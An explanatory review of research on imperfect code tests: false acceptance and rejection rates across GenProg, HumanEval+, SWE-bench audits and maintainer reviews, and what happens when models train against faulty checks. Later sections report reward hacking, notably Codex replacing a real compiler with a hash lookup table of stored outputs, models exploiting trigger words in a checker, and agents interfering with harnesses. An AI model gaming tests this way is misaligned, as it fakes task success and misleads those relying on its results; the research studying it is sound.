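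Stroebl and colleagues looked for this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the extended suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to decide whether those programs were correct. On HumanEval they collected at least 200 programs per task from each model. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. For several of these models, the share was so high that even unlimited attempts would leave them below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

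The extended suites are also finite, so the true ceilings may be lower. Stroebl and colleagues also assumed that the tests never reject a correct program. False rejections would lower the ceiling further. With r = 0.5 in the example above, it falls from 53% to 36%. The only exception is when a = 0, as with a sound proof checker and the right specification, because false rejections then only increase the number of attempts needed.

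Later passes are also less reliable than early ones, because tasks differ in difficulty. With a still at 0.1, an easy task, where half the attempts are correct, usually produces a pass within two attempts, and that pass is 91% likely to be correct. A hard task, where 1% of attempts are correct, takes about nine attempts on average to produce a pass, and that pass is only 9% likely to be correct. After many attempts, the tasks still without a passing program are mostly hard ones.

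If a wrong program does harm, it can therefore be better to stop early. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and varied the penalty for a wrong one. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested in this way, even when computing was free. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all. With a penalty of 4, accepting a program is worthwhile only if it is more than 80% likely to be correct, a threshold that the easy task meets and the hard one does not.

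The limit on what resampling could achieve came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong. On such tasks, a developer would get more from resampling by improving the tests than by generating more attempts.

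## How often is code that passes its tests wrong, and how often is correct code rejected?

Researchers usually measure how often code that passes its tests is wrong by applying a stricter check, such as a larger set of tests or human review. Most then report the share of accepted programs that fail this second check. That share differs from the false acceptance rate a because it also depends on how many correct programs the model or tool wrote. It ranges from about 1% to 95% in the studies below, and an average of these figures would not describe any real situation.

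### GenProg's accepted patches

The problem is older than language models. GenProg, a repair tool for C programs, deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the same program until it finds a version that passes every test. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real software. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-ran GenProg's patches and those of two related tools, RSRepair and AE:

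| Tool | Patches examined | Passed the tests when re-run | Of these, only removed something | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

Of the 414 GenProg patches, 304 gave a wrong output on at least one input from the tests that had accepted them. Most of these cases were due to faults in the test harness. For libtiff, an image file library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked that the program ended with exit code 0, which usually means it finished without an error, but didn't check the image it produced. As a result, they let through 137 wrong patches out of 155.

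In the PHP experiments, the patched interpreter helped evaluate its own tests. The harness also discarded the part of the exit status that records a crash, so a patch that crashed the test script counted as a pass.

After Qi and colleagues set these patches aside, 110 remained that actually passed, and 105 of those (95%) were wrong. The researchers confirmed each fault by writing a test that exposes it.

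Nearly all of the 110 patches amounted to removing functionality. Typically, the only test that used a feature exposed a bug in it, so removing the feature made the test pass. One libtiff bug was an incorrect check for integer overflow. GenProg's patches deleted the check, which reopened an old security hole that let an attacker run code on the machine remotely.

To test how much GenProg's search contributed, the researchers built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 bugs, compared with GenProg's 18, and correct patches for 3, compared with GenProg's 2.

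The researchers also reran GenProg with a repaired harness and the new tests. It produced 13 patches for two bugs, all wrong. After they added two more tests to catch those patches, it produced none. Better tests eliminated the wrong patches but did not help GenProg find correct ones, and few correct fixes were among the changes it could make.

The 95% therefore reflects how rarely GenProg wrote a correct patch as much as it reflects the tests. Wu and colleagues describe a similar collection from a later tool, PraPR, in which 83 of 1,988 passing patches were labelled correct.

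### Patches that overfit their tests

In their 2015 study *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues gave a repair tool one test suite and evaluated its patches with another, a method borrowed from machine learning.

The researchers used 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that first-year students had submitted as homework, such as a program that finds the median of three numbers. Each program had two test suites, each with 6 to 10 tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and the researchers generated the other by running KLEE on a reference solution. KLEE analyses a program to find inputs that reach its different branches.

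GenProg and RSRepair (here under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) used only the instructor's tests. For both tools, the median patch that passed all of these tests passed 75% of the held-out ones. This is a percentage of tests, so it does not give the share of patches that were wrong. But each held-out test describes required behaviour, so a patch that fails any of them is wrong, including the median patch.

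Smith and colleagues call this overfitting: the patch fits the tests it was built on but not the requirement behind them. Several things made it better or worse:

- Patches overfitted more when the tool saw only some of the instructor's tests.
- Patches built on KLEE's tests and judged by the instructor's did much worse than the reverse, so tests that reach every branch of a reference solution are not necessarily good guides to a repair.
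- If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break held-out behaviour than to repair it.

The students overfitted too, and the tools did no worse. The students never saw the instructor's tests, only how many their program had passed, but they could resubmit as often as they liked before the deadline. That was apparently enough for some of them to end up with a program that passed those tests but failed others.

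### Short functions and competition problems

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured the same thing in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* for DeepMind's AlphaCode, a language model that writes programs for programming contests. For each of three collections of problems, the researchers chose 50 problems that a small version of the model had solved and read one passing solution to each. Their "false positive rate" is the share of these accepted programs that were wrong, which is different from the rate a.

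| Collection | Tests per problem | Passing solutions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | about 21 | 60% |
| HumanEval | about 8 | 30% |
| CodeContests, before adding tests | about 12 | 62% |
| CodeContests, after adding tests | about 204 | 4% |

The researchers compiled CodeContests themselves. They made the additional tests by altering existing inputs, for example by raising or lowering a number, and kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. This rule guards against wrong expected answers and inputs the problem does not permit.

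The fall from 62% to 4% is far too large to be chance, though with 50 problems in each sample, HumanEval's 30% could easily be 20% or 40%. Even with more tests, a further 42% of the CodeContests solutions gave right answers but used a method too slow for a contest. These count as wrong if the specification includes a time limit, as it does in a contest.

HumanEval's weakness mattered more than most, because developers were using it to compare their models. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) expanded its tests about 80-fold in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, from an average of just under 10 per exercise to about 764. Their system, EvalPlus, works in four steps:

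1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and proposes a few inputs likely to cause trouble.
2. A program makes many small changes to these inputs without changing their types, such as removing or repeating an element of a list.
3. Checks written for each exercise discard inputs that its description rules out.
4. The reference solution supplies the expected output for every input that remains.

Step 2 would quickly catch the sorting candidate that drops duplicates, because this step turns [3, 1, 2] into lists such as [3, 1, 2, 2], which nobody had thought to include in the tests.

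EvalPlus caught a similar mistake in a ChatGPT program that had passed HumanEval's original tests. The exercise was to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The program sorted the common elements, but then converted the result to a set and back to a list. Python sets do not preserve order, so the program returned [8, 1, 6] for two copies of [6, 8, 1].

With the larger suite, GPT-4's score on the 164 exercises fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Of the 145 GPT-4 programs that had passed the original tests, 20 were wrong, or about 14%. Across 26 models, the largest relative falls ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts the score allowed. Two open models that had not beaten ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on the larger suite.

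Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the 164 reference solutions, or 11%: ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs and three were too slow. One was meant to check whether a date is valid. It rejected dates where "the month has 30 days and the day is below 1 or above 30", but Python groups `and` before `or`, so it rejected any day above 30 in any month, including 31 December. A test that took its expected answer for that date from this function would reject every correct program, so the researchers rewrote the reference solutions before relying on them.

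HumanEval's functions depend only on their arguments, and Wu and colleagues caution that the size of EvalPlus's effect is specific to such functions. A patch to a real project can fail in more ways, because it shares data and outside libraries with the code around it.

### Patches to real projects

Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, examined every patch that passed in one agent's attempt at the full SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from Python projects. The agent was SWE-agent, which lets a model search and edit a project's files, and the model was GPT-4. Three of the researchers compared each of the 251 passing patches with the developers' own fix, and the whole team discussed disagreements:

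| Judgement | Patches | Share of the 251 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 12.75% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.74% |
| Changed different files or functions | 9 | 3.59% |
| The bug report or its comments contained the solution | 82 | 32.67% |
| Correct, but different from the developers' fix | 76 | 30.27% |
| Correct, and more thorough than the developers' fix | 15 | 5.98% |

The first three rows add up to 78 patches, the 31.08% that Aleithan and colleagues attribute to weak tests. The fourth row is a different problem, because a patch copied from the bug report may be correct but shows little about the model's ability.

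The study's best-known result is that the agent's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97% after the researchers removed suspicious patches. The first figure counts 286 tasks, but for 35 of them the logs did not show that every test had passed. The second figure excludes both the 82 copied solutions and the 78 patches that passed because of weak tests. Removing only those 78 from the 251 confirmed passes would leave a score of about 7.5%.

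The 31.08% also rests on weaker evidence than Qi and colleagues' 95%, because the judges compared code and did not have to produce a failing test for each patch. Nine patches that passed the tests were counted as wrong because they changed a different place from the developers' fix, but a bug can sometimes be fixed in more than one place.

One of the paper's examples looks doubtful. The task was to let a program loop backwards through an ordered set in Django, a web framework that stores such sets as dictionaries. The paper calls GPT-4's patch incorrect because it reverses only the dictionary's keys, while the developers' fix reverses the dictionary. But in recent versions of Python, reversing a dictionary yields its keys in reverse order, so the two patches, as described, do the same thing.

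Judgements of this kind are hard even for professionals. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers judging each patch. All five agreed on only 118 of the patches.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong patches among those that had passed the original tests. They collected passing patches from the dozens of agents on the public leaderboards of SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, and ran new tests written by GPT-4o on them. When a patch and the developers' fix gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers read the code to decide whether the original tests had been too weak.

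In one case, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values. An agent's patch removed missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. The patch passed the original test because the x and y values were missing from the same rows, so the lists stayed the same length. It failed a new test in which only an x value was missing.

The study found tests that were too weak on 23 of the 300 tasks in Lite and 26 of the 500 in Verified. On the 23 Lite tasks, the new tests showed that 170 of the 599 accepted patches (28.4%) were wrong. On the 26 Verified tasks, 92 of 584 (15.7%) were wrong. These percentages cover only tasks already known to have weak tests, so they are much higher than the share of wrong patches among all patches the benchmarks accepted.

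Yu and colleagues also repaired the log-reading software, as described earlier. Django's logs could put a test's name and its result on different lines, with a description between them. The original software then recorded the description, such as "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Such errors affected the lists of required tests for more than half the tasks in both benchmarks. Every patch whose outcome changed after the repair had been wrongly counted as a pass. The new tests also caught some of these patches.

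Amazon's agent had led the Verified leaderboard with 275 accepted patches, but 7 of them (2.5%) were wrong. The runner-up, devlo, had 3 wrong out of 271 (about 1%). After both repairs, the two agents were tied at 53.6%.

These low figures are minimums, because an accepted patch might still fail a test that GPT-4o did not write. Another check is to run all of a project's existing tests, not just those the benchmark selects. In the PatchDiff study, which Wu and colleagues review, this check alone rejected 68 of 877 previously accepted patches.

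### Would the maintainers accept it?

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, know better than outside judges what the code is meant to do. In a March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Two maintainers were from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. Five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

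The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR asked them to review it as they would in their own project, but without requiring it to include tests.

Maintainers also turn down good work, so METR gave them 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

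After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Both figures are based on all tasks, including those where the model's patch failed the tests. The published figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the model's patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches.

None of this means that the other 63% were wrong. A maintainer who asked for changes had to give the main reason, and METR distinguished three:

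- the patch did not properly fix the problem;
- it broke other code;
- its quality was too low, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Only the first two groups are functional failures, since a patch in the third may meet the specification on every input. The 24 points therefore measure how far a test score overstates readiness to merge, and the share of passing patches that were functionally wrong must be smaller than the share the maintainers rejected.

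The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches that did not fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 failed fewer tests than 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would send back many of the additional passing patches for quality alone. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

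Small complaints account for only part of the gap. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable. METR counted every passing patch rated above 80% as a success, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

The comparison with people is uneven in other ways. Human developers normally revise a patch after a review, but the models had only one attempt. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the quality problems. The maintainers could not run the project's automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The study includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

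### When tests reject correct code

Of all the programs a model writes, a share rp are correct and fail the tests, and a share (1 − a)(1 − p) are wrong and fail them. So

share of rejected programs that are correct = rp / [rp + (1 − a)(1 − p)]

Suppose the tests make both kinds of mistake equally often, with a and r both 10%:

| Share of programs that are correct, p | Accepted programs that are wrong | Rejected programs that are correct |
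|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 1% | 50% |

With the same tests, false rejections are a negligible share of a weak model's failures but half of a strong model's. In practice, *a* may also rise with a stronger model, as it did from Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o in Iyengar's comparison.

In a small check, METR had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on one task (3.7%). With so few tasks, the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly a fifth.

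OpenAI tried to remove unfair tests from SWE-bench when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and progress had slowed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. The company chose those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, which is 82 tasks:

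- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required a particular way of writing the fix.
- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for behaviour that the description did not mention.
- The other 7 had faults of various kinds.

A task from Pylint, the linter, is an example of the first kind. A user wanted the tool that draws class diagrams to read Python's type annotations. The developers' fix happened to include a new function, `get_annotation`, which their test file imports by name. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails at the import, before any test checks its behavior.

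The second kind appears in a task from SymPy, a mathematics library. The task description covers one problem, in which a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic misses the root 0. The developers' change fixed that and two other reported problems, and their tests cover all three. Models often fixed only the described problem and failed the tests. Such a patch satisfies the description but doesn't fix everything the developers intended to fix, so its rejection counts as false only if the description is treated as the specification.

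The 59.4% applies only to the audited sample. Models are more likely to fail tasks with unfair tests, so those tasks were more likely to be sampled. If the engineers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are faulty, but the audit gives no way to estimate how many of the other 362 are. The 59.4% also counts tasks, so it is not the false rejection rate r, which counts programs. Narrow tests will still accept a correct patch that happens to use the right name.

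METR's 3.7% and OpenAI's 59.4% can both be true, largely because the two organizations chose cases differently. METR's failed patches came mostly from older models, which often fail because their code is wrong. OpenAI looked only at tasks that a fairly strong model kept failing, where the tests are much more likely to be at fault.

Unfair tests can also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter, which the task description does not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django 4.1 or 4.2 and expected hidden tests to check for it. A model not trained on Django's later versions might write an equally good fix and fail the tests.

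OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

This audit started from all 731 public tasks. An automatic filter examined each task's instructions, its tests and the models' attempts, and marked 286 tasks as suspicious. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks were broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

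Unlike the 59.4%, these percentages refer to the whole public benchmark. They are calculated as if the 445 tasks that the filter did not select were all sound, so any faults in those tasks would raise the percentages.

OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds. Three can make a correct or reasonable patch fail: tests that are too strict, descriptions that leave out requirements the tests enforce, and descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. The fourth is tests that check too little and accept incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review with AI agents. So the 30% covers both false rejection and false acceptance, and should not be read as a rate of false rejection alone.

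A model can also pass a broken task. If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model passes 80.3% of all tasks, then it passes at least 10% of all tasks even though they are broken. The model may have written an incomplete fix that weak tests accepted, guessed an unstated requirement, or memorized the original change.

OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures, because those models are scored on both benchmarks. But the Pylint and SymPy tasks are public, so anyone can confirm that their tests require things the descriptions leave out.

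Fixing tests that accept wrong code can easily make them reject correct code, and vice versa. Wu and colleagues report that the SWE-ABS project's stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches. The project first had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, because those tests depended on incidental behavior of the developers' own fix.

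## What happens when a model is optimised against an incomplete test suite?

The false acceptance rate *a* depends on which wrong programs the model produces, and optimisation changes that mix. Because optimisation favours programs that pass the tests, a growing share of the remaining wrong programs are ones the tests cannot detect.

Suppose 50% of the programs a model writes for the sorting task are `sort_d`, 45% are `sort_a` and 5% are `sort_c`. The two tests from the opening example reject every `sort_a` and accept every `sort_c`. They accept a tenth of the wrong programs, so a = 0.1. If training then stops the model from writing any program that fails, it writes `sort_d` 91% of the time and `sort_c` 9% of the time. The tests accept every wrong program it still writes, so a = 1.

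The model has improved, since 9% of its programs are wrong instead of 50%. But it can't learn anything more from these tests, and a developer who still relied on the old figure of 0.1 for the share of wrong programs that pass would greatly overestimate how many errors the tests catch.

Comparisons between models suggest the same thing. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accepted a much larger share of GPT-4o's wrong programs than of a weak model's. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty checks used as rewards, describes a language model that judged answers without reference answers to compare them with. Its false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers became stronger. Neither comparison followed one model through training, and Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates come from fixed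 sets of outputs.

### One wrong program among eight

In GRPO, the training method from the opening example, the technical name for a program's push is its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model samples eight sorting programs. Two are correct, one is `sort_c`, which has the duplicates bug, and the other five fail even simple tests. If the tests miss the bug, three programs receive a reward of 1. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each passing program has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29.

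The table compares this with a suite that catches the bug, and adds a group in which no program is correct:

| Group of eight | Tests catch the bug? | Correct programs | `sort_c` | Other wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 1 `sort_c`, 5 others | yes | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 correct, 1 `sort_c`, 5 others | no | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 0 correct, 1 `sort_c`, 7 others | yes | none | 0 | 0 |
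| 0 correct, 1 `sort_c`, 7 others | no | none | +2.65 | −0.38 |

Because the test is missing, training on the first group reinforces `sort_c` instead of discouraging it, and reinforces the correct programs less strongly. The effect is larger in the second group, where `sort_c` is the only program that passes. A false acceptance therefore affects training most on hard tasks, where the model rarely or never writes a correct program.

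### When the errors are random

The simplest theory assumes that errors strike at random. The tests accept each wrong program with probability a and reject each correct one with probability r, whatever the program looks like. A correct program then earns an average reward of 1 − r, and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is

J = (1 − r) − a = 1 − a − r

GRPO subtracts the same group mean from every reward, which leaves this difference unchanged. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ, so the average advantage of a correct program exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. In a large group, σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of programs that pass.

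J is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one that accepts or rejects at random. Compilation also has J = 0 on the four sorting candidates because it accepts them all.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for a model over many rounds of training:

- If J is above 0, the share of wrong programs shrinks towards zero. Errors only slow this down, so at J = 0.5 training takes roughly twice as many steps.
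- If J is 0, nothing pushes the model in either direction.
- If J is below 0, wrong programs earn more on average than correct ones and eventually take over.

The first prediction requires the model to write a correct program at least occasionally, because training cannot reinforce a program that never appears.

To test these predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight programs per group. They ran the tests, then randomly flipped some of the verdicts before assigning the reward. The table gives the share of 594 other problems that the model solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

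| J | a | r | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The fall at J = −0.1 is surprisingly steep for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers that hit the length limit and received no reward, which would have lowered J further.

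The two rows with J = 0.3 show that a and r are not interchangeable, since rejecting 70% of correct programs (r = 0.7) did less damage than accepting 70% of wrong ones (a = 0.7). The difference in σ can explain this. When 12.8% of programs are correct, the check with r = 0.7 passes about 4% of all programs, so σ is about 0.19 and J/σ is about 1.6. The check with a = 0.7 passes about 74%, so σ is about 0.44 and J/σ is about 0.7. These values assume large groups. With groups of eight, the difference is smaller but in the same direction.

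The experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, when every run with errors was still behind the run without them, so it does not show that training with errors eventually catches up. Many trainers also penalise a model for drifting far from its starting point. With this penalty, Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts that the model settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so more training would not close the gap.

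Other models have not always followed the theory. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in a mathematics experiment when rewards were flipped for 30% of questions, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value. In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems after training with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with none flipped.

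Qwen models can also improve when the reward carries no information. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the problems before. A Qwen model's improvement under a faulty reward is therefore weak evidence that the reward was informative.

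### Errors shared by a whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that the effect of random errors also depends on how they are distributed within a group. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and scored it by the average share of unit tests its programs passed on 90 other problems. In one version, they flipped the results of a whole group together.

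Without errors, the model scored 89.0%. With shared flips, its score stayed within 1 point of that at every tested rate up to 20%, was about 2 points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40%. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could exceed 1 point. Some papers, including Gupta and Joshi's synthesis, cite a tolerance of 15%, which comes from an earlier version of the study.

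Flipping results separately for each program, or for each test of each program, lowered scores more. At a rate of 10%, it reduced the best scores of Qwen3 8B and a second model, GLM4 9B, by about 3 to 5 points. Plesner and colleagues ran each of these versions only once or twice, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

A flip shared by the whole group reverses every advantage. In the first group of eight above, the three programs with +1.29 would receive −1.29, and the other five +0.77. If this happens to a fraction f of groups, the average update is 1 − 2f times the correct one. This multiplier equals J, because a and r both equal f.

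Separate flips have the same J but can also create differences in reward where there were none. If all eight programs fail, a shared flip gives them all a reward of 1 and their advantages remain zero, but a flip that affects only one gives that wrong program an advantage of +2.65. This may explain part of the extra harm, though Plesner and colleagues caution that the algebra alone is not enough to tell which kind of error produces the better model.

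Both experiments drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem. A wrong program that benefited from an error in one round would probably be hurt by one in another, so the errors tended to cancel out. Tests that miss the bug in `sort_c` miss it every time, so a test suite's errors do not cancel out in this way.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, separate a check's random errors from its systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on other features of the answer, for example if the check accepts any answer that contains a certain word. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false acceptance exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that behaviour.

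Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always determine the right answer. They deliberately added one fault at a time to this checker and trained small models against it:

| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower progress, but a similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy rises, then stalls below the normal level |
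| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6% |

With a correct checker, the model's accuracy reached 85.6%. A checker that wrongly rejected some correct answers did little lasting harm, because the model learned to avoid the format that triggered the rejections. With a checker that accepted near misses, almost every answer earned the full reward by about step 50, which left almost no differences in reward for the model to learn from.

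The two trigger words had different effects because the model learned a way of answering along with each word. When it began an answer with "Certainly", it usually did the arithmetic properly. Under the "python" reward, it wrote a short program and then made up the output because it could not run code. In one example it gave −33.054 where the right answer was 79.637.

The theory of random errors would not predict the collapse to 0.6%. The faulty checker accepted every right answer, so r was 0 and J = 1 − a could not fall below 0. But the theory assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance, and this checker always accepted answers containing "python". If working through the problem gives the right answer 60% of the time, its average reward is 0.6, while an answer containing "python" always gets a reward of 1. Training therefore favours "python" answers.

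The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome either, since some faults caused a collapse even though the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first. To predict the damage, Egashira and colleagues had to know how often the untrained model produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger earned. When they used a correct checker every tenth step, training that would have stalled was only delayed, but preventing the collapse required a correct checker every second step.

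These experiments used planted faults and arithmetic, and ordinary tests may not contain shortcuts as easy to find. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on MBPP's original tests and found no increase in the share of wrong programs that passed.

The wider evidence that Gupta and Joshi gathered fits this division. Random errors in a check mostly slow learning, exploitable errors make learning stall or collapse, and systematic errors that the model cannot exploit have a gradual or limited effect. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a check is wrong than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. The evidence is narrow, however. Of the 46 studies in their synthesis that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. They found no training studies of checks on agents that work through long tasks.

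### Searching for a program that passes

Optimisation can also exploit weak tests when nobody trains the model, because a coding agent that keeps editing a program until the tests pass is optimising the program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 30 large programming tasks. They ranged from a reader for the JSON data format, whose reference solution is about 1,500 lines long, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

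For each task, the agent received a written specification and a visible set of tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. A held-out set tested the features in combination. For a database, separate visible tests checked joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a held-out test could require all three in one query. The researchers call the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate the "reward hacking gap".

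The agents tested were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and an open-source agent running several other models. Scores on the visible tests were close to 100% in most settings, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and held-out scores averaged between 43 and 48 points under each of three search methods.

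The largest gaps grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the value that only a tenth of runs exceed, and found that this percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

The fit has an R² of 0.21, so length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The longest tasks are also different kinds of program from the shorter ones, such as compilers and linkers. Each search step had a limit of 10 minutes, or 20 for compilers, which may also have contributed to failures on the largest tasks.

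When asked to build a C compiler, Codex ran the visible test programs through the GCC compiler and stored their outputs in a table of about 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" computed a hash of each source file (a short code that identifies the text), looked up the stored output, and produced a program that printed it. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software ranked candidates by their visible score, so it selected the lookup table instead. As in the arithmetic experiments, optimisation favoured a shortcut that nearly always earned the reward over a genuine attempt that often failed.

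### Is the gap reward hacking?

The lookup table counts as reward hacking even under a strict definition. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines it as a rise in the training reward while the true objective falls. When the search moved from the real compiler to the lookup table, the visible score rose from 53% to 97% and the held-out score fell from 43% to zero. Some agents have gone further and interfered with the harness.

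*The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes wrong programs that pass because the tests are weak from those that pass because an agent actively exploits a leak of information, and calls only the latter "reward hacking". When Zhao and colleagues inspected SpecBench programs by hand, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the gap arose because features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a join. The researchers write that this was not deliberate.

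An honest programmer's code would also show a gap between tests that use one feature and tests that combine several. If a program handled each feature correctly in 90% of the situations where people use it, it would pass about 90% of the single-feature tests. If its faults were independent, it would pass only about 66% of the tests that combine four features (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Fixing only the failures in the visible, single-feature tests would then widen the gap from 24 points to as much as 34.

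Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones in SpecBench, as one would expect if the main problem were ability. To separate the effect of ability from that of missing information, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could combine the features once the tests required it. But that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one accounts for 9 points. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. The researchers conclude that some combinations were hard to implement.

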